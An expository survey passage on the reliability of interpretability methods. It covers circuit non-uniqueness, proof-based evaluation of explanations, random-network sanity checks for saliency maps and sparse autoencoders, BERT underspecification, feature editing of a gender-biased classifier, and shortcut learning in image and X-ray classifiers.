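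Researchers still dispute how much this matters in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) changed the statistics of the input while keeping the task the same, in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The search returned circuits with different parts that were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and its circuits were not interchangeable. The results are compatible because the two papers varied different things, but the second result is more troubling for anyone who wants to file a circuit with a regulator as the explanation of a model's behaviour.

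*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) comes closest to repeating the brute-force search on real language models. For each question, it tests every subset of the group of neurons that researchers would normally report. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

The explanation also depends on which parts of the network make up the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were consistent across inputs but largely the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between inputs. A circuit may therefore be too general to explain a task or too specific to cover all its inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping the example inputs for equivalent ones can change the circuit substantially,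 and proposes guarantees of stability as a remedy.

### Rival accounts of the same networks

Two research teams encountered this problem with a more general version of modular addition. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining two of them. One element, the identity, changes nothing when combined with another. Every element has an inverse that undoes it, and when three elements are combined in order, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair is combined first. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called S5, in which combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other. A network trained on S5 receives two rearrangements, x and y, and is trained to output the result of combining them.

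Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks use representations. A representation ρ gives every element a matrix, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. On this account, the network's score for answer z is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of a product:

score(z) = trace( ρ(x) · ρ(y) · ρ(z⁻¹) ).

If z is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle and the trace is 2·cos(w(a + b − c)), so this algorithm is a more general form of the Clock. The account explained 95–98% of the variation in scores in four networks that add modulo 113, but only 59% in one S5 network. The four addition networks used different sets of three or four frequencies, although their test losses were all between 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.9 × 10⁻⁷.

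*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) describes a different algorithm for the same task. In this account, each neuron corresponds to a set of possible answers, such as all 24 rearrangements that move a particular object to a particular place. These sets are cosets, meaning shifted copies of a smaller group inside the larger one. When the right answer is in the neuron's set, the contributions of x and y to the neuron cancel. When it isn't, the neuron can raise the scores of answers outside the set. Many such neurons together single out one answer.

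Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both patterns in every network they examined. The two earlier teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the network carries out the matrix multiplication, and Stander and colleagues' description fit many possible choices of weights, including some that would perform badly.

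Wu and colleagues' own account combines the two. The network learns a small set of points that every rearrangement maps onto itself. For S5, these can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The network needs at least one neuron for every ordered pair of points, so at least 25 for this set. This explains why, in the earlier results, networks learned one of two S5 representations much more often than the other, even though their matrices are the same size. The more common one needs only five points, while the other needs ten, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

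### An explanation as a proof

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They turned an explanation into a program that proves a lower bound on the network's accuracy:

1. Build an idealised network that does exactly what the explanation describes.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised network, or at least a number that the lead can't fall below.
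3. Calculate the most by which the real network's lead could be smaller.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the possible loss in step 3. The real network must get all of these right.

If the right answer leads by 3 in the idealised network and the real network's lead can be at most 2 smaller, the right answer still leads by at least 1 in the real network. If the lead could be 4 smaller, the program can't count that pair as correct, even if the real network gets it right.

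A wrong explanation produces a low bound rather than a false guarantee, because step 3 measures the distance to the real weights. An explanation also has to save work, since running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives a perfect bound without any understanding. Wu and colleagues' account implies that the idealised network treats all pairs alike, so one run is enough to check that network.

They trained 100 networks on S5 and compared the bounds:

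| Method | Average bound on accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the rest. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found 45 networks that visibly did not fit their explanation, for example because some of the necessary pairs of points were missing. Among the other 55, the bound averaged 91.7%.

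Accuracy gave no sign that the researchers understood only about half of their networks. The loss was a partial sign, since it was higher in some of the networks that departed from the account, but Wu and colleagues discovered the gap because their proofs failed. That discovery is probably the best argument for the method. The zero for the coset account is less conclusive, because Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about everything that account leaves open, and they concede that some of those assumptions may have been too harsh. A tight bound for one explanation also doesn't rule out a rival with an equally tight bound.

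Interventions had been less informative here. Stander and colleagues had used a series of them to support the coset account, but when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network where that account can't be right, the results still appeared to support it.

It is unclear how far such proofs can go beyond toy tasks. Gross and colleagues developed them on one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The main obstacle was that small errors with no pattern add up, and a proof has to assume they all push in the worst direction.

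### Attribution maps from random weights

An easier check is to apply an explanation method to a network that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this for attribution maps, which show which parts of an image most affected a network's answer. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the map each time. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, where there is no reason for a map to highlight the parts of an image that matter for its real class.

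Some methods gave maps that depended on neither the network nor the training data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes what happened to a picture of a bird. The plain gradient map, which shows how sensitive a score s is to each pixel, changed a lot. In the map that multiplies this gradient by the pixel itself, the bird's outline remained visible throughout:

map value at pixel i = x_i · ∂s/∂x_i.

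This happens because the image is one of the two factors. Even if the gradient is pure noise, dark pixels with values near zero stay near zero in the map, so the shape of the bird remains visible.

According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed. Many methods still produced a sensible-looking explanation of a zero when the digit classifier had been trained on random labels and did no better than guessing. The choice of measure also mattered, since some numerical comparisons showed a change between maps that looked nearly the same.

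Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to edge detection, which needs no training or model. They conclude that these methods are unsuitable for tasks that depend on the model or the data, such as debugging. This is a narrower claim than saying that attribution maps are useless. Passing the test doesn't prove that a map is right, and the textbook treats passing as a minimum requirement.

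### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations using a learned dictionary of features. They used Pythia, a family of public language models, in sizes from 70 million to about 7 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
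- the model at the start of training;
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout or everywhere except the embeddings;
- a control in which every occurrence of a word received a fresh random vector, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

The test used 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature based on text that activated it. The model was then given passages with some words marked and used the description to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active.

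On these scores, the trained and random models were far closer to each other than either was to the control. The same was broadly true of standard measures such as how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. The published version is titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

The control suggests that this happens because even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for that word, and a feature for one word is easy to describe. In a model at the start of training, one feature responded to the word "trainers" regardless of its meaning, in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes.

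Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. Features became less tied to single words in the later layers of trained models, but not of random ones. The trained models contain something more abstract that the average scores didn't reflect. The researchers claim only that high average scores are not evidence that autoencoders learn something extra from trained models, and explicitly don't claim that they learn nothing extra.

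*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept the trained network but fixed at random either the directions in the autoencoder's dictionary or the pattern of when its features are active. These partly random autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variation. This result is harsher than Heap and colleagues' because it concerns trained networks and includes a causal test. It doesn't refute every individual finding. Gorton's curve detectors, for example, filled gaps in a family that researchers already knew.

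### Making the control routine

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment. Neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. In the paper's AI equivalent, a probe on a language model with random weights could predict, better than chance, whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

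As with Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network, beating chance is therefore weak evidence. The paper proposes comparing the trained network with B randomised copies. If r of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is:

p = (1 + r) / (1 + B).

If none of 20 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The copies need no training, and some versions of the test take no more compute than one run of the model. Vision researchers already use such checks on new methods. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation on its own maps and reports that the maps change a lot.

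A random network is a weak baseline. Doing better than it shows that training made a difference, but not that the proposed explanation of that difference is correct. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a common test for matching autoencoder features to concepts rejected every meaningless feature it was given. But when the researchers ablated the features that passed, only some had effects specific to their labeled concept.

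## Text classifiers with equal test scores and different rules

The two-cue networks had equal losses because nothing in their data separated the cues. Ordinary training on real sentences can also produce networks with similar test scores but different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of a text classifier. The copies scored almost the same on held-out data but very differently on sentences designed to detect a crude rule. Another team later compared the weights of the same 100 models.

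### One hundred copies of BERT

All the copies started from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned each copy, or trained it further, on a task called natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The sentence pairs came from MNLI, a public dataset. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

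On 9,815 held-out pairs, every copy got between 83.6% and 84.8% right. The copies also tended to make the same mistakes. Two copies agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average, and there were 526 pairs that all 100 got wrong.

McCoy had earlier helped to build another test, HANS, which includes sentence pairs on which crude rules fail. One such rule is word overlap, which assumes that a sentence implies any sentence made of its words. The rule correctly predicts that "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" implies "The secretaries saw the actors", but wrongly predicts that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". HANS includes both kinds of pair, and the only answers are "implied" and "not implied", so guessing would score 50%.

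| Sentence pairs | Worst copy | Average | Best copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, word overlap gives the right answer | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, word overlap gives the wrong answer | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On pairs where the word-overlap rule fails, the average copy does much worse than guessing, so it mostly follows the rule. The best copy gets only 55% of these pairs right. The copies therefore rely on word overlap to different degrees, and none has stopped using it.

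Almost every copy makes the same mistake on passive sentences, predicting that "The student was stopped by the doctor" implies "The student stopped the doctor". Training leads to this mistake whatever the seed, so choosing a different copy wouldn't help, although it would help a great deal with swapped subjects and objects.

The held-out score can be a poor guide to which copy to choose, even for ordinary data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examines 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the basic version of BERT on another sentence-pair task. The 15% of runs that scored best on one held-out set were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on a second one, so most of their lead on the first was luck. Runs of the larger version of BERT differed more consistently across held-out sets, so a high score on one set was some evidence of a better model.

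### Underspecification

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat this as a problem for the whole field, not just language. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 50 networks learned to replace symbols. All scored above 99% on ordinary test data. The networks were also given other tests, and on the one where their scores varied most, accuracy ranged from near zero to over 90%.

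Underspecification makes distribution shift harder to deal with. When runs of the same training procedure differ this much, engineers who see one model pass a special test learn little about the model that replaces it after retraining, even if the data and the code are the same. McCoy and colleagues therefore recommend testing several runs before drawing conclusions about a type of model.

They suspect that the loss has many low points that the training algorithm is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences determine where a run ends up. To reduce this variation, they suggest using models with a stronger built-in bias toward the right kind of rule, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. Their experiment probably understates the variation, because all 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights.

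### Averaging the weights of two models

If runs really do end up at different low points, it should be possible to see this in the weights, without any special test sentences. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for it in the 100 models that McCoy and colleagues had published. Take two models with weights θ_A and θ_B and mix them:

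θ_α = α·θ_A + (1 − α)·θ_B.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture changes gradually from model B into model A. Each mixture is a working network with its own loss, L(θ_α). The barrier between the two models is the largest amount by which that loss exceeds a steady change from one model's loss to the other's:

barrier = max over α of [ L(θ_α) − (α·L(θ_A) + (1 − α)·L(θ_B)) ].

If the models have losses of 0.4 and 0.5 and the halfway mixture has a loss of 0.7, the barrier is at least 0.25. Juneja and colleagues used a slightly stricter measure, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line. They computed it for every pair of models, using 512 ordinary MNLI items and α in steps of 0.1. They then used a clustering algorithm to group the models with small barriers between them.

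The algorithm found one cluster of 88 models and another of 12:

| | 88 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, word overlap gives the wrong answer | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The 12 models behave as if a sentence were an unordered bag of words. The other 88 are more sensitive to grammar, but they also use a crude rule, that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. The rule fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply "The artist slept". Models that avoid this mistake tend to be among the 12, probably because they don't detect clauses at all.

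*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes splitting the models by barriers as essentially equivalent to splitting them by their word-overlap scores. This seems too strong, because the averages and spreads that Juneja and colleagues report imply that cluster membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in those scores, and the 88 models still differ a lot among themselves.

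This method uses the models' weights but doesn't explain what individual neurons do. It can show that two models belong to different clusters, but not how either one behaves. Juneja and colleagues needed the HANS test set to find out which cluster ignores word order. The method also requires other models for comparison, so it is of little use to someone who has trained only one.

A barrier also doesn't necessarily mean that two models follow different rules. Suppose one network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a second has the same two neurons in the opposite order. They compute the same function, but averaging their weights makes both input weights zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero. Juneja and colleagues checked for this kind of reordering and found that their models' neurons were already aligned. Two models can also follow different rules with no barrier between them,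 as the networks that use only x1 or only x2 do in the two-cue example.

The ordinary test score also separated the clusters better than it appears to. The gap between the clusters on MNLI is only half a percentage point, but that is 2.5 times the typical spread within a cluster. In a second experiment, where the models decided whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates, the gap in ordinary scores was seven times the spread within the larger cluster, compared with 2.4 times on a special test with reordered words. Someone who had trained 100 models could have noticed this without inspecting any weights, but not from a single score of 83.9%. The comparison slightly favours the ordinary score, because Juneja and colleagues used the same held-out data to measure the barriers.

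Using the weights has the practical advantage of needing no held-out data, since the barriers still predicted word-overlap scores when Juneja and colleagues measured them on training data. They also found that Quora models near the centre of a cluster moved further into it as training went on, so it may be possible to spot a bad run early.

It is less clear how widely this applies. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 models stood apart, and it did better than the others on unfamiliar material. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters. BERT's clusters also largely disappeared when the researchers trained the small classifier on top of the network before training the rest.

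### A profession classifier that learned gender

Researchers have to examine a model's parts to learn which rule it uses. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* for a classifier that sorts short biographies by profession. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

The classifier is a small addition to Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. Marks and colleagues already had sparse autoencoders for each layer of this model, trained on general text. They used them in a procedure called SHIFT:

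1. Estimate how much each feature matters to the classifier's answers.
2. Have a person read the features that matter and decide which ones are relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the small classifier on the same biographies as before.

In step 1, the effect of a feature is the change in loss when its activation a goes to zero. Testing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so the researchers estimate the effects from gradients. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

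effect ≈ (slope of the loss with respect to a) × (0 − a).

If a feature has an activation of 2 and the slope is −0.3, removing it should raise the loss by about 0.6. In practice they used gradients at ten points between the activation and zero, which is slower but more accurate.

This left 67 features. For each one, the researchers read passages that strongly activated it, drawn from a large collection of general text, and looked at which words became more or less likely when they removed the feature. They removed one feature that responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, but kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN". They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant.

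They then measured accuracy on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, based on the training data's pairing of gender and profession. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50% in this column.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
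|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Uses only similarity to 20 chosen keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features removed by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

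The person's choices worked as well overall as an automatic ranking that had access to the balanced labels, and better for the worst group. After retraining, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data from the start.

The table also shows that the ordinary test score would have been misleading. Half of the balanced biographies fit the training pattern and half break it. Accuracy on the half that fits equals profession accuracy plus gender accuracy minus 50 points. For the original classifier, this is 99.3%, compared with 24.5% on the other half. After the repair and retraining, the two figures are 95.1% and 91.1%. Held-out biographies from the original source would all fit the pattern, so out-of-sample accuracy would fall by about four points, and an engineer who judged the repair by that score alone would reject it.

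Most of the knowledge needed came from the person. The autoencoders produced a list of features to read, but the training data could not show that gender was the wrong cue. Someone had to know that the task was about professions and that "née" has nothing to do with being a nurse. This was easy here but would be much harder with, for example, medical images, where even an expert may not know which cues are legitimate. The researchers had also planted the gender cue themselves, so they knew what they were likely to find.

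Methods that take less work could do some of this. A tester who suspected that the classifier relied on gender could change "she" to "he" in a biography and see whether the classifier's answer changed. An engineer could remove names and pronouns before training, though the baselines don't include this repair. The keyword method in the table also needs no balanced labels. It uses human knowledge of which words *should* matter, such as "hospital" or "tenure", and closes more than two thirds of the gap between the original accuracy and the best accuracy.

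Reading features has an advantage when nobody suspects the cue beforehand, but only if people can interpret the features. Marks and colleagues gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. On average, human raters scored the neurons that mattered most to this classifier 36.0 out of 100 for interpretability and the features 81.5. The raters came from an online group of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might find the features harder to interpret.

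Lee and colleagues warn that edits of this kind may fail under distribution shift, because a feature found in data where gender and profession are correlated may play a different role in data where they aren't. In this case the edit did work on data without the correlation, perhaps partly because the autoencoders had learned their features from general text rather than from the biased biographies. But one small classifier is too little evidence to tell whether such edits generally work under distribution shift. The autoencoders also leave 1–15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, so inspecting their features would miss any information about gender in that part.

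### Predicting which answers will be wrong

Someone who understands how a model normally solves a task might also notice when it stops solving it that way. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with about 8 billion weights. They tried to predict whether the model's answers to new questions were right, without knowing the correct answers.

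In one of their tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The underlying algorithm makes two comparisons, one with each limit. Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, works like this:

1. On ordinary questions, find the combination of activations that holds an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit.
2. Run the model on the new question and copy that part of its activations into runs on several old questions that the model answers correctly.
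3. Count how often the output changes as the algorithm says it should.

If the copied activations hold a proper intermediate result, they should have the right effect regardless of the rest of the question. If they often don't, the model probably isn't using its usual method on the new question, and its answer is suspect.

The obvious rival is the model's confidence, the probability that it gives to its own answer. Huang and colleagues compared the two using a score called AUC-ROC. It is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They changed the questions in two ways for each of five tasks. The table gives one change per task and the best result for confidence:

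| Task | Change to the questions | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits | Different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Which of two people a sentence refers to | Names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts | Different worked examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
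| Following an instruction | Rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Simulation was the best method in eight of the ten tests, but its lead was large in only some of them. The last row does not show which method is better, because repeated runs of simulation varied by 0.056. In the price task, a simpler version of simulation that compares only the first words of the output scored 0.624, no better than confidence. Simulation's higher score on that task required a rule for extracting the answer from the output.

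Ordinary probes did well until the questions changed. In the price task, a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt scored 0.955 on familiar questions and 0.627 after the currency changed, while simulation scored 0.907 and 0.856. The probe had presumably learned to rely on something that correlated with correct answers in the familiar questions but did not cause them. Some activations in early layers did affect the answer strongly but still predicted correctness poorly, perhaps because the model computes them properly even when it goes wrong later.

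To use the method, researchers must already know roughly how the model solves the task. Huang and colleagues took their algorithms from earlier work. They say that causal methods don't beat confidence on the exam questions, which cover many subjects and share little except their format. Simulation also needs several extra runs of the model for each answer.

The method also gives a warning only once a new question has arrived, so it can't be used to predict which kinds of question will cause trouble. It is still useful in a deployed system, where nobody has labelled the incoming questions. If the aim is only to measure the model's accuracy after a change, labelling a few hundred of the new questions would do that directly.

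### The special test came first

For the BERT models, an external test called HANS revealed the difference three years before Juneja and colleagues compared the weights. It also identified the rule, which comparing the weights did not. HANS takes less computing too, because it only requires running each model on a list of sentences, while comparing all pairs of the 100 models took 114 hours on a graphics processor. When such a test already exists, it makes sense to use it before looking inside the models.

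But HANS's designers built it because they suspected that classifiers relied on word overlap. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers have often discovered such shortcuts by chance or intuition. For instance, people tried showing earlier classifiers only one of the two sentences and found that the classifiers could often still choose the right label. Lee and colleagues hope that inspecting networks could reveal these faults without guesswork. Barez and colleagues are more cautious, and say it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

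The Quora models are modest evidence for looking inside a network. They form clear clusters, but the special test with reordered words separates the clusters less well than the ordinary score does. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the test may not capture the real difference between the clusters. If so, researchers found a difference by examining the weights before anyone had written the right test for it.

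The biography classifier comes closer to what Lee and colleagues want, because a person can find the gender cue by reading 67 features, without balanced data. The evidence would be stronger if that person had not known beforehand which cue was there.

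## Shortcuts in image classifiers: horses, X-rays and woks

Marks and colleagues planted the gender cue in the biography classifier themselves, but researchers have also found shortcuts in image recognition that nobody planted. They often call reliance on such shortcuts the "Clever Hans" effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, recounts that Hans was a horse who seemed to understand human language. He had learned to rely on his questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer when he didn't see a face.

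### The horse tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the picture with fixed formulas and trains a linear classifier on the summary.

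Their score was average precision, which is high if the classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above pictures that don't:

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Aeroplane | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Dog | 42.3% | 76.2% |
| Bird | 45.9% | 80.8% |

The two classifiers look equally good on horses by test score. But the Fisher vector classifier relied mainly on a copyright tag near the bottom left corner of the image, which came from a website with horse pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs have the tag, in both the training and the test data, so using it raised the classifier's test score. Researchers had used this benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tag.

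Comparing scores class by class would not have revealed these shortcuts. The biggest gaps are for birds, dogs and sheep, while the classifier's oddest rules were for horses, boats and aeroplanes. It recognised boats largely by the water below them and aeroplanes partly by empty sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it on a picture of a shipwreck on land, which it classified as an aeroplane.

The best-known shortcut in this literature was found in a Fisher vector classifier, which isn't a neural network. The neural network in the same study did not use the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues think this is because it had already learned what horses look like from ImageNet, which has several horse-like classes. The Fisher vector classifier also has separate weights for different regions of the picture, which makes it easy for it to rely on one corner.

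### Passing the score back to the pixels

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a way to make attribution maps. It starts from the score for a class and divides it among the neurons that produced it, then among the neurons that fed those, and so on back to the pixels. If neuron j has relevance R_j, and neuron i contributed z_ij to its activation (typically i's activation times the weight), then:

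R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_i z_ij ) · R_j.

Each neuron passes on all the relevance it receives, so the total stays the same at every layer, and the relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score.

Suppose a picture has only two parts, a tag (t) and a horse (h), each 1 if present and 0 if not. One hidden neuron computes 3t + h, another computes 2h, and the score is the first plus half the second. When both parts are present, the activations are 4 and 2 and the score is 5. The first neuron has a relevance of 4, of which 3 goes to the tag and 1 to the horse. The second has a relevance of 1, which all goes to the horse. The map therefore assigns 2 to the horse and 3 to the tag, and removing the tag would lower the score by the same 3.

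But the credit the map gives to part of an image doesn't always match the effect of removing that part. For example, suppose a network's score is ReLU(t + h) − ReLU(t + h − 1), where t and h are 1 if the tag and the horse are present and 0 if they aren't. When both are present, the score is 2 − 1 = 1, and LRP gives each half the credit. Yet removing the tag leaves the score at 1.

An attribution map assigns each part of the input a share of the score. It doesn't show which channels detect the tag or what happens when they are removed, so it is weaker evidence about the mechanism than an intervention on channels, such as Bau and colleagues' ablations. Lapuschkin and colleagues themselves note that making a map doesn't require understanding individual neurons. The tests on randomised networks also showed that some methods produce convincing maps that hardly depend on what the network learned.

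The researchers therefore tested the tag directly. When they edited it out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". The neural network's output barely changed when they removed the tag. These tests are better evidence than the map, and anyone can run them without access to the classifier's internals, but the researchers got the idea of testing the tag from the map.

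### Sorting the maps into groups

Finding the tag by hand means looking at maps one by one. To speed this up, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Make an attribution map for every picture of a class and shrink each map to the same small size, such as 20 × 20.
2. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
3. Put the links in a matrix W, with 1 for each linked pair and 0 otherwise, and compute L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix with each map's number of links.
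4. Count the eigenvalues of L that are close to zero. This is roughly the number of separate groups.
5. Have a person look at the groups.

Step 4 works because each group with no links to the rest adds one eigenvalue of exactly zero. For example, four maps that form two linked pairs give eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the researchers look for a jump after the first few small values.

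SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps for horse pictures. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on the wooden hurdles at riding competitions. In the other two it was on the tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The same analysis of the photographs themselves found only one group, so sorting the data without looking at the classifier would have missed the tag.

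SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in how the neural network classifies aeroplanes. The network takes square pictures, so the researchers had extended each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges. For aeroplanes in flight, this usually adds smooth blue strips at the top and bottom. In one group of aeroplane maps, much of the relevance was on those strips. The researchers had earlier checked maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this.

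They then tried other ways of making the pictures square. On photographs of aeroplanes, strips of random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, and sky-blue strips lowered it much less. On photographs of other things, strips of a plain, suitable colour raised the aeroplane score, especially at the top and bottom. This is better evidence for inspection than the horse tag, because it concerns a neural network, nobody suspected the cue, and the tests confirmed it. The network still relied mostly on the aeroplanes themselves, though.

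The maps also helped to correct a misleading behavioural result. The neural network recognised horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles, which suggested that it used the hurdles. But in its maps, the relevance was on the horses and the riders' knees. Photographers often shoot jumping horses from the front, so these pictures show the horse in an upright pose that the network recognises easily. Editing the hurdles out would test more directly whether the network uses them.

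### X-rays from other hospitals

A shortcut like the horse tag could be dangerous in medicine. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health, 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from Indiana. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on held-out X-rays from the hospitals that supplied their training data.

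One possible reason is that a network can rank patients better by recognising the hospital. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals, and that 30% of patients have pneumonia at the first and 2% at the second. A network that recognises only the hospital can give every patient at the first a higher score than those at the second. On held-out X-rays pooled from both hospitals, it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 76% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital, or at a third one, the figure is 50%.

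Computing the score separately for each hospital is a simple way to test for this shortcut without looking inside the network. That test can miss cues that vary within a hospital, such as the view position, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest. Patients too ill to stand often have their X-ray taken from the front, so the view can be a clue to how sick someone is. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) reports that a network trained to be insensitive to the view did better on X-rays from other hospitals than an ordinary network did. This suggests that the ordinary network had used the view, or something closely related to it.

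External data and inspection provide different information here. Tests on images from outside hospitals showed that the networks' scores were too optimistic, which is more urgent to know before using them on patients. But a lower score doesn't show the reason, because the patients, the machines and the way doctors label the images may all differ. Zech and colleagues therefore say only that performance *may* partly reflect an ability to exploit confounding information.

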